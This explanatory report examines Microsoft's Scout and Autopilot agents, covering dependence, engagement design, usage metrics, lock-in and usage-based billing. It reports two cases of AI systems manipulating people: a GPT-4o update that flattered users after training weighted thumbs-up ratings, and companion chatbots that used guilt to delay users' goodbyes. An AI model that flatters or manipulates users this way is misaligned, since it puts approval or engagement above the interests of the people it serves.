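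The bigger risk is the knowledge that nobody else has. Before Scout, the accountant would have asked colleagues about some of these matters, and they would have remembered parts of the answer. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using AI for work tasks reduces people's intention to ask colleagues for help. The 248 workers in the study judged fictional situations, so it doesn't show that they stopped asking. A human assistant would also have known some of the exceptions, but according to Microsoft's Command Line article, the team that built Scout has no traditional executive assistant and uses its own prototypes all day.

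While filing by hand that week, the accountant might also discover mistakes, such as train tickets that Scout had been putting under the wrong code since March. An employer could get the same benefit without a security problem by asking staff to do each delegated task themselves once every few months. This would preserve some of their skill and show which instructions were missing from the files.

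### Do all good tools create dependence?

A defender of Scout could argue that every good tool makes people dependent. Few accountants could run a large company's books with pen and paper, but that is no reason to ban spreadsheets. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing and that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. People lost some abilities by adopting these inventions, but they gained much more.

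This defence works well for many of Scout's chores. Someone who stops working out for themselves when six people are free to meet loses almost nothing, so for work like this the daily dependence in the leaked plan is harmless.

The defence fails when the tool is unreliable. Everybody notices when the electricity goes off, but an agent can send a plausible report with a wrong figure in it, and people may continue to trust it for months. An agent needs to be more reliable when it handles tax deadlines than when it sorts newsletters, because missing a tax deadline can cost a lot of money. Microsoft advises Scout users to review the results of their own agent skills carefully, because it does not validate them.

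It also fails when people need the old skill to check the tool. Lee and colleagues cite the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a person, who then gets too little practice to handle them. For example, the people who could program best were the most likely to fix the hidden programming mistakes. An accountant can forget which buttons to press in the expense system, but needs to remember what a legitimate expense looks like. The leaked passages show no sign that the team had considered which skills its users would need to keep.

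Finally, the defence assumes that people chose to depend on the tool. Many Scout users may have little say, since their employer chooses the software. Even a voluntary user may not have decided to give up a skill. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews described coding skills "getting rusty" because AI now generated all the code. Another said that people who don't use AI fall behind those who do. Someone who faces that pressure can notice a skill fading and still have a good reason to keep using the tool.

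## Engagement: design that raises use, and what usage figures show

The ClawPilot team judged its pilot by how often and how intensively employees used the app, and by how many kept using it. These engagement measures can rise for good or bad reasons. An accountant may open Scout ten times a day because it files expenses well, because it files them badly and needs correcting, or because the finance director told everyone to use it.

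Engagement-maximising design means choosing features because they raise use, whether or not users would endorse the extra use. Suppose a team tests two versions of a morning summary. The first puts the important news at the top, and people close it after a minute. The second hides the news behind three clicks, and people stay for four minutes. If the team keeps the second version because people stay longer, it is maximising engagement, even though few users would welcome the extra time.

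The definition depends on the team's reason for a feature, which outsiders rarely learn. A team might add a reminder about an unfinished report because it wants the report finished or because it wants people to open the app. Android Authority notes that many social and AI platforms treat engagement as a key internal metric and change their features to keep people on the platform longer. The published parts of the ClawPilot plan show that the team valued engagement, but not that it ever chose a feature solely to increase it.

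### Eyal's cycle

The best-known recipe for habit-forming products comes from Nir Eyal, a writer who previously worked in video games and online advertising. His book *Hooked* describes a cycle of four steps:

- Trigger: something prompts the person to open the product. At first this may be a notification, and later a feeling such as boredom.
- Action: the person does something easy, such as scrolling.
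- Variable reward: the person gets something pleasant, but cannot predict what or when.
- Investment: the person puts in something that makes the product better next time.

Eyal writes in *The Hooked Model*, a summary on his website Nir and Far, that the more often people go through the cycle, the more likely they are to start it without an outside prompt. Fortune (2017) considered Instagram a perfect example. A notification brings someone to the app, where they scroll and see a few good pictures. They then post a picture of their own, and the reactions to it produce the next notification.

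The variable reward step most resembles gambling, since few people would play a slot machine that returned the same small sum on every pull. The investment step is less sinister. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a blog about books and decision-making, Eyal's examples of investment are inviting friends, stating preferences, building "virtual assets" and learning new features. Pinterest, for example, uses the pictures a user collects to choose what to show next.

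Scout relies heavily on the investment step, since every stored preference and agent skill makes the next request easier. The leaked plan's "skill and tool ecosystem" fits this step closely, although the quoted passages never mention Eyal. The action is also easy, because the user only has to type a single line of text. Scout's "mini mode" is a mild, optional trigger. Microsoft's user guide describes it as a small window that the user can keep on top of other programs and call up with a keyboard shortcut.

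Scout doesn't seem to have a variable reward designed into it. An accountant wants expenses filed the same way every month, and a surprise is usually a mistake. Scout's results do vary, because language models are not fully reliable, and programmers who compare their coding agents to slot machines may be responding to that sort of variation. But the variation is a defect, which Microsoft has good reason to reduce.

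Eyal also proposed judging a product's ethics by whether its makers would use it themselves and whether it would materially improve its users' lives. The Scout team meets the first criterion, since its members use their own prototypes all day. The second is harder to judge, and high usage does not show that Scout meets it.

### Flattery learned from ratings

A company can also unintentionally make a product that pleases people against their interests. A clear case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

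Training caused the flattery. During training, a scoring system gives each of the model's answers a number called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model towards answers that score well. OpenAI combined several rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery down.

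For example, suppose a user asks whether a budget is sound. An answer that points out a mistake scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while one that praises the budget scores 5 and 9. The first answer wins if only accuracy counts, but if both scores count equally, the praise wins with an average of 7 against 6, and training pushes the model towards praise.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials did not catch the problem, and that nobody had tested specifically for excessive friendliness. Some experts had expressed concern about the model's style, but OpenAI went by the positive results. ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger.

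OpenAI's explanation shows that users' immediate reactions are a poor guide to what is good for them, and clicks and return visits have the same weakness. But this case is only partly about engagement, because a thumbs-up records approval rather than use, and the explanation doesn't show that the flattery kept people chatting longer.

Scout could learn to flatter in the same way. An accountant who asks whether the board report is ready would probably prefer to hear yes. Scout has a memory, and Microsoft lists feedback on individual responses among Scout's features, but the company has not said whether it trains a model on that feedback. If engineers use the feedback only to find faults, there is little to worry about.

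### Apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, are a cruder example. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to chatbots on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

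The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell, though from a low base, since people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that counted only messages would have wrongly judged the tactics a success.

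Nobody has reported that Scout does anything like this. It would also make little sense in an agent that carries on working after the user leaves. The techniques compare with Scout's June version as follows:

| Technique | Scout, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Present in a mild form: an optional window that stays in view |
| Easy action | Present: a one-line request |
| Variable reward | No designed one known |
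| Investment | Present: memories, agent skills, automations |
| Flattery learned from ratings | Unknown |
| Delayed goodbyes | None known |
| Streaks, points or endless feeds | None known |

Scout therefore has the parts of Eyal's cycle that any useful personal agent would have, and apparently lacks the parts that most worry regulators and psychologists. That could change as Microsoft adds features. Copilot already makes more suggestions of its own. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) announced a start page called Home, which proposes things Copilot could help with and may recommend handing a complex request to Cowork, the version that carries out longer tasks. Whether Home maximises engagement depends on how Microsoft chooses the suggestions. Users would probably approve if it keeps the ones that save them the most time, but might not if it keeps the ones they click on most.

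### What the pilot's figures measure

Software companies usually calculate daily use, retention and intensity, the three things the leaked plan boasted of, as follows:

- Daily over monthly users = average number of people active on a day ÷ number active at least once that month.
- Day-n retention = number of people from a starting group who are active on day n ÷ size of that group.
- Actions per user = total number of actions ÷ number of active users.

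If 1,000 people install an app on 1 May and 600 of them use it 30 days later, day-30 retention is 60%. Some companies count anyone who returns on day 30 or later, which gives a higher figure, so a retention rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

"Active" also needs a definition. In its Copilot usage report, Microsoft counts people as active if they submit a prompt, but not if they only open the chat pane. This rule is sensible, but the threshold is low. On Microsoft's separate dashboard for managers, an employee is an active user after one action in 28 days, and a "returning user" after one action in each of two consecutive periods. An employee who asks Copilot one question in May and another in June is therefore both. The dashboard also groups people by intensity, and the top band by default is 11 or more actions.

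None of these figures measures whether using Scout did any good. In an invented example, two companies each give Scout to 1,000 employees. Staff at the first mostly use it for standard invoices, while staff at the second use it to write short replies to lawyers, which are quick to write by hand but need careful checking.

| | Invoices | Replies to lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees given Scout | 1,000 | 1,000 |
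| Active during the month | 800 | 800 |
| Active on an average day | 600 | 600 |
| Daily over monthly users | 75% | 75% |
| Day-30 retention | 60% | 60% |
| Actions per daily user | 10 | 10 |
| Time one task takes by hand | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time spent instructing Scout | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Time spent checking | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Average time spent repairing mistakes | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
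| Result per task | 2.5 minutes saved | 1 minute lost |
| Result per daily user | 25 minutes saved | 10 minutes lost |
| Result for the company per day | 250 hours saved | 100 hours lost |

A product team that saw only the first six rows could not tell the companies apart and would count both as successes, although one gains 250 hours a day and the other loses 100.

People may keep using a tool that wastes their time because each loss is small, and some losses come days later, such as when a lawyer writes back to ask what a sentence meant. Typing a request also feels easier than writing a reply, even when the whole process takes longer. Some employees may have no choice, because their manager expects them to use AI.

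### Background runs

Usage figures are even harder to interpret for an agent like Scout, which can act while nobody is using it. If an employee sets the heartbeat to every 15 minutes from nine to six, Scout runs 36 times a day. Suppose 100 of the 200 inactive employees at the invoice company do this and then never open Scout again. If every run counts as an action, the company's daily total rises from 6,000 to 9,600 and its daily users from 600 to 700. Actions per daily user rise from 10 to almost 14, although no employee is doing anything more.

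Retention has a similar problem. An automation that sends a report every Monday will keep its owner "active" until someone turns it off, even if nobody has read the report for months.

If background runs don't count, the 100 employees instead appear to have abandoned Scout, even though it may be sorting their mail very well. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard partly solves this problem for automatic summaries by counting them only if somebody views them. But when Scout sorts an inbox correctly, the employee may have nothing in particular to view.

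The leaked plan measured intensity by "chats, queries, workflows, skills", and the app's listed jobs included running recurring workflows. Some of the intensity that the team celebrated may therefore have come from ClawPilot running workflows by itself, but the published quotations don't show how the team counted them.

Counts of chats and queries are also misleading because they can rise when Scout performs badly. If Scout gets a spreadsheet wrong and the user has to ask three more times, the number of queries quadruples. An improved version that got it right the first time would look less engaging. In its Command Line article, Microsoft promised that Scout would take over tasks for people "without the need for constant prompts". The better Microsoft keeps this promise, the fewer prompts each task should need.

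Customers now face the same difficulty. Microsoft's *MC1462914* (2026) notified administrators in August that they could export a list of everyone who had used an agent in the previous 30 days, with each user's number of sessions and date of last activity. Microsoft suggested using the list when reviewing licences, but the notice doesn't specify whether an unattended run counts as a session. This will matter to more companies as background agents spread. On 17 November, Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot, its Copilot product for background work, to Frontier customers.

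### Telling value from compulsion

Even perfect usage records would not show whether people wanted to do what they did. Economists have found a way to estimate this for phones. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

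The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of these apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps nearly an hour less per day while the offer lasted, and still used them about 20 minutes less per day in the three weeks after it ended. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, because using them less made people want them less later.

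A habit may be welcome, though, as with brushing one's teeth. To find unwelcome use, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to set any. A person who already uses Instagram exactly as much as they want has no reason to set a limit that would reduce their use. But the people with access to the tool cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They evidently expected to use the apps more than they now thought right, and wanted help to prevent it.

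The 16% is probably too low to capture the whole problem, since people could ignore the tool or set loose limits. The researchers therefore built a mathematical model in which use depends on how much people value the apps, on habit and on temptation, the pull they would rather resist. They fitted the model to the experiment's results and calculated how much people would use the apps without temptation. By this estimate, self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on the apps.

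The figure depends on the model's assumptions, and people who volunteer for a study of phone use may not be typical. It is still much better evidence than a questionnaire about feeling addicted, because people showed by their choices that they wanted to use the apps less. Almost a third is a lot of unwanted use, but it also means people endorsed more than two thirds of their time on apps that critics often call addictive by design.

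The 31% figure does not carry over to Scout, which has no feed to scroll through, but the method would transfer better. An employer could let a random half of its staff set limits on Scout, such as no more than five checks of the log per day or no new requests after seven in the evening. If these employees then used it much less than their colleagues, some of the earlier use was probably unwelcome. If their use didn't change, the heavy users were probably getting what they wanted from Scout, or their workload left them no room to cut back. The employer would have to ask them which. Paying people to use Scout less would be less informative, because an accountant who had forgotten how to file expenses without it would be as slow to cut back as one who used it compulsively.

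### Turning "time back" into a measure

Microsoft's answer to the leak was that it wanted to give people "more time back". That is a better goal than engagement, and an employer can measure it:

time back = time the task would have taken by hand − (time instructing + time checking + time repairing)

The time spent fixing Scout's mistakes has to include other people's time. If Scout sends a meeting invitation with the wrong date and eight colleagues each spend five minutes sorting it out, the mistake takes up 40 minutes, although the person who delegated the task may notice only five. Scout also saves no time when it does a task that nobody would have done by hand. If it writes a weekly summary that ten people feel obliged to read, it takes up their time, though the summary may be worth having for other reasons.

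Microsoft already gives Copilot customers an estimate that sounds similar, shown on a dashboard as "Copilot assisted hours". It is calculated mainly by counting actions, with each search, summary or piece of writing counted as six minutes. The six minutes come from two Microsoft studies. In one, 163 office workers found information six minutes faster with Copilot, and in the other, 147 people drafted a blog post six minutes faster with it.

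The formula multiplies use by a fixed number, so it can never show a loss. It credits both invented companies with saving 600 hours a day, because each has 600 people taking ten actions at six minutes per action. The company that really saves 250 hours appears to save more than twice that, and the one that loses 100 hours appears to save just as much. At the dashboard's default rate of $72 an hour, each would see a benefit of $43,200 a day.

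Copilot gets even more generous credit for meetings. If somebody sits through an entire hour-long meeting and then opens Copilot's recap, the dashboard still records a full assisted hour. Microsoft warns that the metric is a "general estimate" and calls the hours "assisted" rather than "saved", but it also says employees can reinvest their "time savings". The optional staff survey doesn't correct the problem, because its four statements are all about benefits, such as finishing tasks faster, and none covers checking or fixing Copilot's output.

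Trials of office AI have come closer to measuring how much time workers get back, though none has measured all of it. The best is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025), a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 companies. The researchers randomly chose which workers got an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used the tool spent two hours less per week on email and worked less outside their regular hours. The drop in out-of-hours work is especially relevant because that time went back to the employees themselves. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of workers' tasks.

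The study measured activity on people's computers, so its result doesn't depend on whether users liked the tool. Time spent instructing the AI and checking drafts inside the email program would also reduce the measured saving. But the study could not track every later correction to the AI's work, and three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. The tool helped with drafts and summaries but did not carry out tasks in the background, so the two-hour saving is weak evidence about Scout.

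Self-reported time savings are less reliable. In a British government trial of Copilot, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff in a separate pilot at the Department for Business and Trade also reported saving time, but when the department evaluated the pilot, it found no good evidence that this had made it more productive. The staff may have overestimated the savings or spent the extra minutes on things the evaluation did not capture.

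People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is still relevant, because there is no obvious reason why better tools would make people better at timing themselves.

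Nobody appears to have published such a trial of Scout, so "more time back" remains an aim. An employer could test whether Scout achieves it by introducing the agent to its teams in random order, timing a sample of tasks, and checking some of the finished work for mistakes a month later.

### Is all software meant to be addictive?

One of the two Microsoft employees who spoke to 404 Media asked whether making software "addicting" wasn't the goal of every major technology company. If so, the leaked plan would be unusual only because it states that goal openly.

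The claim seems true if "addicting" just means that people come back, since every company that sells subscriptions wants that. But nobody would find that troubling, and the employee's colleague was clearly objecting to something worse. The claim is false if "addicting" means that people use a product more than they think they should. A payroll program succeeds when it takes ten minutes a month, and people ideally never think about their backup software until a disk fails, so the makers of such products gain nothing from compulsive use.

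The best examples for the employee's side are companies that depend on advertising, the business model that Battelle linked to addictive design. Microsoft relies on advertising less than its rivals do, but it owns LinkedIn, a social network with a feed and ads. Its incentive to hold people's attention therefore varies by product.

Office software falls somewhere in between. An employer pays for Microsoft 365 whether its staff spend one hour in it or eight, so Microsoft has little reason to waste their time. But the employer also decides whether to renew, and Microsoft encourages it to consider usage when deciding. In the Copilot dashboard, Microsoft describes people with "high engagement" as prime candidates for a paid licence. This gives a product team a reason to raise usage figures even if it doesn't care how long people spend on screen, and billing by use would strengthen that reason.

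Even if every technology company wanted compulsive users, that would explain the heading "Make people addicted" without excusing it. The employee's remark is most useful as a reminder that Shahine's team worked in an industry that treats high retention as good news almost by definition. The team could show that it had a different standard by removing a feature that raised daily use but wasted people's time. The published parts of the plan contain no target for time saved, so the team could not have used them to decide when to remove such a feature.

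## Lock-in: what daily dependence is worth to Microsoft

An accountant can depend on having an AI agent without depending on Microsoft's. If switching to another agent took an afternoon, Microsoft would have to keep its customers by offering a good product at a fair price. Lock-in begins when switching is so difficult or expensive that customers stay even when another product is better or cheaper.

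Economists call the cost of leaving a switching cost. It includes fees and working hours, and also the mistakes people make while a new product is unfamiliar. If two products are equally good, a sensible customer stays as long as:

extra price paid by staying < cost of moving

Suppose a company has 50 accountants who use Scout, and a rival offers an equally good agent for $20 per person per month. Each accountant would need six hours to rewrite agent skills, explain preferences again and correct the new agent's early mistakes. At $50 an hour, that comes to $15,000 for all 50. A security review and setup would add $5,000, so switching would cost $20,000. Spread over 50 people and two years, that is $16.67 per person per month. Microsoft could therefore charge about $36 per person per month, and the company would still spend less over those two years by staying with Scout.

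If the accountants could export what Scout had learned and needed only one hour each, moving would cost $7,500, or $6.25 per person per month. Microsoft could then charge only about $26. In this invented case, a good export button would save the company $10 per person per month, even if nobody used it.

A user who leaves Scout after a year may have a lot to rebuild, compared with almost nothing after a week. The daily dependence in the leaked plan could therefore become worth money to Microsoft, whether or not anyone there intended it.

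### What would have to move

The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in what appears to be a translation of TechCrunch's launch report, wrote that an assistant becomes harder to give up the more people invest in training it. It also reported Shahine's view that an agent becomes more capable as people turn their working habits into memories and agent skills. Those memories and skills therefore also make Scout harder to leave, unless users can take them along.

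Microsoft's user guide for the desktop preview gives a fairly clear picture of what they could take:

| Item | Can the user take it to a rival? |
|---|---|
| Finished documents | Yes, from an ordinary folder |
| Custom agent skills | Yes, as text files, though some steps may need rewriting |
| Built-in agent skills | No, they are part of the app |
| Memories | The user can view and delete them; the guide describes no export |
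| Past conversations | The user can search them; the guide describes no export |
| Automations | The guide describes no export, but the user can copy the instructions by hand |
| Permissions | No, the user has to set them again |
| Connections to accounts and other tools | No, the user has to sign in again |

The guide has more information about importing. Users can import automations from GitHub, and "imported" is one of the three origins a memory can have.

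A skilled user could probably get the memories out, but few of the office workers the leaked plan was aimed at would go looking for the file that holds them. According to A Guide to Cloud, an independent blog, that file is called m-memory.json and is stored on the user's computer, and Scout keeps its connections to other tools in a similar file. JSON is a text format that people and programs can both read. A user could also ask Scout to list everything it remembers about their preferences, though it might leave something out. A rival agent that runs on a language model could use these notes even if they were untidy, so moving should be easier than it was with older office software, which often needed data in an exact format.

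Losing the permissions matters less than it seems, because someone who has clicked "Always allow" for a year may benefit from deciding again what an agent can do without asking.

Work IQ, the service that builds a picture of how each person works, is harder to replace because it draws on a whole organization's emails, meetings and files. Law (2026) reported in *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* that Microsoft would open it to outside developers on 16 June, so that other agents could use the same knowledge. That makes it easier to replace Scout, but not to leave Microsoft. Microsoft charges for this access by use, according to its *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, so a customer who replaced Scout with a rival's agent could end up paying both companies.

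The agent's identity raises a similar problem. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others would also get their own identities in Entra, its directory service for companies. An administrator can then supervise a rival's agent in the same place as Microsoft's. This makes it easier for a customer to change agents but gives it another reason to keep Entra.

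Spataro wrote in Microsoft's Ignite announcement that employees can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organization allows it. So any lock-in would come mainly from what surrounds the model, such as the memory, the connections and Work IQ.

### How much OpenClaw helps

Because OpenClaw is free, a customer could in principle use it to set up an agent similar to Scout, which limits what Microsoft can charge. Law reported that Microsoft was also contributing its policy controls, which restrict what an agent may do, to the OpenClaw project. Microsoft would have had little reason to give these controls away if it wanted to lock in its customers.

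But free software needs people to run it. The company with 50 accountants would have to host OpenClaw, connect it to email and calendars, keep it secure and answer for its mistakes. If one engineer spent a quarter of a $120,000 job on this, it would cost $30,000 a year, or $50 per accountant per month. A company with 5,000 users might spread the cost over more people, so OpenClaw is probably a better way to avoid lock-in for large customers than for small ones.

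An easier version for companies, OpenClaw Enterprise, is on its way. Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, describes it as an open-source system for managing many agents that does not tie customers to one supplier. In November its developers still recommended it only for internal pilots. Quickenden, a technology consultant, thought Microsoft's agent would suit organizations that already relied heavily on Microsoft's security products. That is probably true, but it also shows how one purchase from Microsoft can make the next more attractive.

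### From Scout to Autopilot

Law reported in June that Microsoft was aiming for a general release of Scout in October, but Microsoft left the date open in its notice to administrators, as reproduced by itelio. On 30 July, Microsoft still called Scout "an early, experimental experience" in notes reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Scout Updates & Release Notes* (2026). By then Scout could retrieve transcripts of Teams meetings, book rooms, manage inbox rules and run automations on schedules such as the last Friday of every month. Users could also keep some of its workspaces in OneDrive or SharePoint, where colleagues could access the files.

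On 25 September Microsoft announced a redesigned Copilot app with three parts. Home combines chat with Cowork, Code lets employees build small programs by describing them, and Autopilot is an always-on agent. Microsoft's announcement, reposted on a Windows forum as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*, promised a private preview of Autopilot at the end of the month. Autopilot had no general release in October, and on 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft began offering it to customers in Frontier. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in the conference announcements, of which only 76, not including Autopilot, were generally available.

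Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, described Autopilot as "previously called Scout". Microsoft's own texts support a looser connection. In June the company called Scout "our first Autopilot", so Autopilot was then the name of a category. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), published on 20 November, uses it as the name of a product and doesn't mention Scout. The two also differ in important ways:

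| | Scout desktop app, June | Autopilot, November |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's computer | The cloud, and optionally company-managed computers |
| Whose identity it uses | The user's | Its own |
| How the customer pays for AI use | Through GitHub Copilot | Through usage-based billing in Microsoft 365 |
| Who can get it | Frontier customers | Frontier customers |

Autopilot is therefore best described as Scout's successor. It has the same purpose and the separate identity that Microsoft had promised for Scout, but it is more than a renamed version of the June app. Microsoft also ran a private preview of Autopilot before offering it to Frontier customers, who had been able to use Scout since June. According to InternetUA's version, the agent in TechCrunch's June demonstration was called Sebastian, and Quickenden saw an Autopilot with the same name on stage at Ignite. The shared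 name suggests continuity, although Microsoft may simply like using it for demonstrations.

The move to the cloud may have made leaving harder. Constantin reports that Autopilot has its own memory and workspace there, so a user may no longer find a memory file on the laptop. Microsoft's introduction explains how to create an Autopilot but not how to take its memories elsewhere. It also describes projects that last for weeks and involve several colleagues. An organization that changed agents during a product launch would have to move unfinished work as well as one person's preferences.

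### From GitHub's meter to Copilot's

Microsoft metered the use of Scout from the beginning. Each user needed a paid GitHub Copilot licence, and according to Microsoft's overview for administrators, Scout used that person's GitHub account for "token billing". Tokens are small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so a longer task normally costs more. Law reported that Microsoft planned to sell Scout as an add-on to E3 and E5, two of its subscriptions for organizations, but had not confirmed a price.

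Quickenden wrote in November that customers pay for Autopilot by use and that the $30 Microsoft 365 Copilot licence does not include it. Microsoft confirms the billing method in its introduction, which lists "usage-based billing required" as part of the setup but gives no price.

Cowork, the Copilot agent for longer tasks, is the best clue to how Microsoft might charge for Autopilot. According to Neowin's *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork now generally available with usage-based billing* (2026), customers need a Copilot subscription and also pay for Cowork in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. The number of credits depends on the model's work, the information it retrieves, the tools it uses and how long it runs. Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide August 2026* (2026) gives the same price for agents that organizations build in Copilot Studio, billed at the end of each month. If Autopilot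 works the same way, customers may struggle to predict how many credits a task will use.

Billing by use changes what daily dependence is worth. Suppose the 50 accountants each use 100 credits on a day when they work with the agent, and each credit costs Microsoft 0.6 cents to provide. One group uses the agent every Monday, four days a month, and the other every working day, 20 days a month. The table compares a flat fee of $20 per person with billing by use:

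| Per month, for 50 accountants | Mondays only | Every working day |
|---|---|---|
| Credits used | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Microsoft's cost | $120 | $600 |
| Revenue from a flat fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Left after costs, flat fee | $880 | $400 |
| Revenue from billing by use | $200 | $1,000 |
| Left after costs, billing by use | $80 | $400 |

With a flat fee, Microsoft earns less from the accountants who use the agent daily, because it pays for the extra computing. It still wants them to use the agent enough to renew. With billing by use, it earns five times as much from them as from those who use the agent only on Mondays. The cost and the number of credits are invented, but Microsoft will have an incentive to increase use whenever it charges more for a credit than the credit costs to provide.

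None of this requires more screen time, because Microsoft can earn money whenever the agent is working, even while the user is asleep. So it can sincerely promise people "more time back" and still profit when they hand over more work. The danger is that customers will pay for wasted work. An agent that checks an inbox every 15 minutes may use credits all day without finding anything, and a report that takes four attempts will probably cost more than one that is right the first time. Microsoft would earn more from these failures in the short term, unless customers complained or left.

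### Customers' cost controls

When the bill rises with use, a finance director has good reason to ask what the agent is doing. Microsoft provides a dashboard where administrators can set budgets, alerts and hard caps on spending. Spending policies determine who can use credits and how many, according to Microsoft's billing overview. The dashboard at first covered only Cowork and access to Work IQ, though Microsoft said it was adding more agents. Autopilot has its own page showing spending, the most active groups and the tools they use most, but Microsoft's introduction doesn't mention a hard cap.

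Microsoft is also trying to make the bills easier to accept. Spataro wrote that Copilot's automatic model choice reduces spending on easy tasks, and Microsoft announced tools for forecasting costs and judging whether AI is worth the money. These should help, but Microsoft has a conflict of interest when it measures the value of its own product. Its existing estimate of "assisted hours", for instance, can never show a loss. In an interview with Cloudwell, Sébastien Levert gave the better advice to match spending to the value of the work.

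Defaults also matter, particularly for small companies without a full-time administrator. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that from 2 November Microsoft would switch on usage-based billing by default for eligible services under its Copilot Business licences. A company that never checks the setting may not realise it is being charged for usage until the bill arrives.

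Dependence also weakens the caps. If the accountants reach their limit on the 25th of the month, they have to do the month-end report without the agent. A team that still knows how can accept the cap and work more slowly, but one that has forgotten will ask the finance director for more credits. The cap then serves as a warning but no longer controls spending.

### Who can refuse

At work, the employer buys the agent and an administrator makes it available. The employee may come to rely on it without comparing it with another product.

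The employer has the strongest right to refuse, because it can decline to pay, and the administrator has the next strongest. Microsoft's Frontier page lists "no access" as the default, and administrators can open the programme to everyone or to selected groups. They could also disable Scout or restrict it to certain people, according to Microsoft's FAQ. For Autopilot, they decide who gets access and whether the agent's actions "auto-approve". An employee who wants to check every email before it goes out may therefore need the administrator to agree.

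Employees have some choice about whether to start using an agent. In June they had to install Scout and sign in to use it. With Autopilot they have to create the agent, pick its goals and approve its plan before it begins work. But if a manager sets deadlines that assume everyone has an agent, employees who refuse one will have to work late to meet them.

Employees have even less say over keeping the agent. An administrator can remove it after a year to save money, even if an employee relies on it. Employees who change jobs will probably have to leave their Autopilot behind too, since it runs inside the employer's Microsoft 365 environment. The employer has good reason to keep it, because its memory may contain confidential information. But an employee who spent months teaching the agent may have to start again at the next company.

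Agents also affect colleagues who never asked for one. Microsoft describes an Autopilot that watches its user's channels, follows up on conversations and joins discussions in Teams, so people who refuse to use one may still have to reply to a colleague's. The Autopilot works within the organization's permissions, but Microsoft's introduction describes no way for colleagues to stop it from using their messages.

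KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* reports that, in organizations enrolled in Frontier, Microsoft is turning on a feature that sorts Cowork activity and agent sessions by type of work. This could help employers see which tasks are worth the money. It could also make it easier to spot employees who use agents less, so an employer that wants real consent should promise not to judge people by this data.

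Employers buy the agent but employees use it, which can work for or against Microsoft. Employees who rely on an agent may press their employer to renew, making it harder for the employer to switch. But a finance director who sees only the bill may cancel an agent that the staff love. Microsoft therefore benefits most when employees want to keep the agent and the employer can see that it is worth the price.

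### The advertising suggestion

A MediaPost headline suggested that Microsoft could also make money from dependence through advertising, with addiction as its "hidden ad metric". This is speculation. Nobody has reported that Microsoft plans to put advertising in Scout or Autopilot, or to show advertisers how dependent users are, and the published passages of the leaked plan don't mention advertising.

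If people always accept the first hotel their agent suggests, hotels might pay a lot to be that suggestion. Microsoft could base its price on the share of suggestions people accept without looking further. This would suit a free household agent better than an office one. An employer that pays for each task would have good reason to object if the agent booked a more expensive hotel because the hotel had paid Microsoft.
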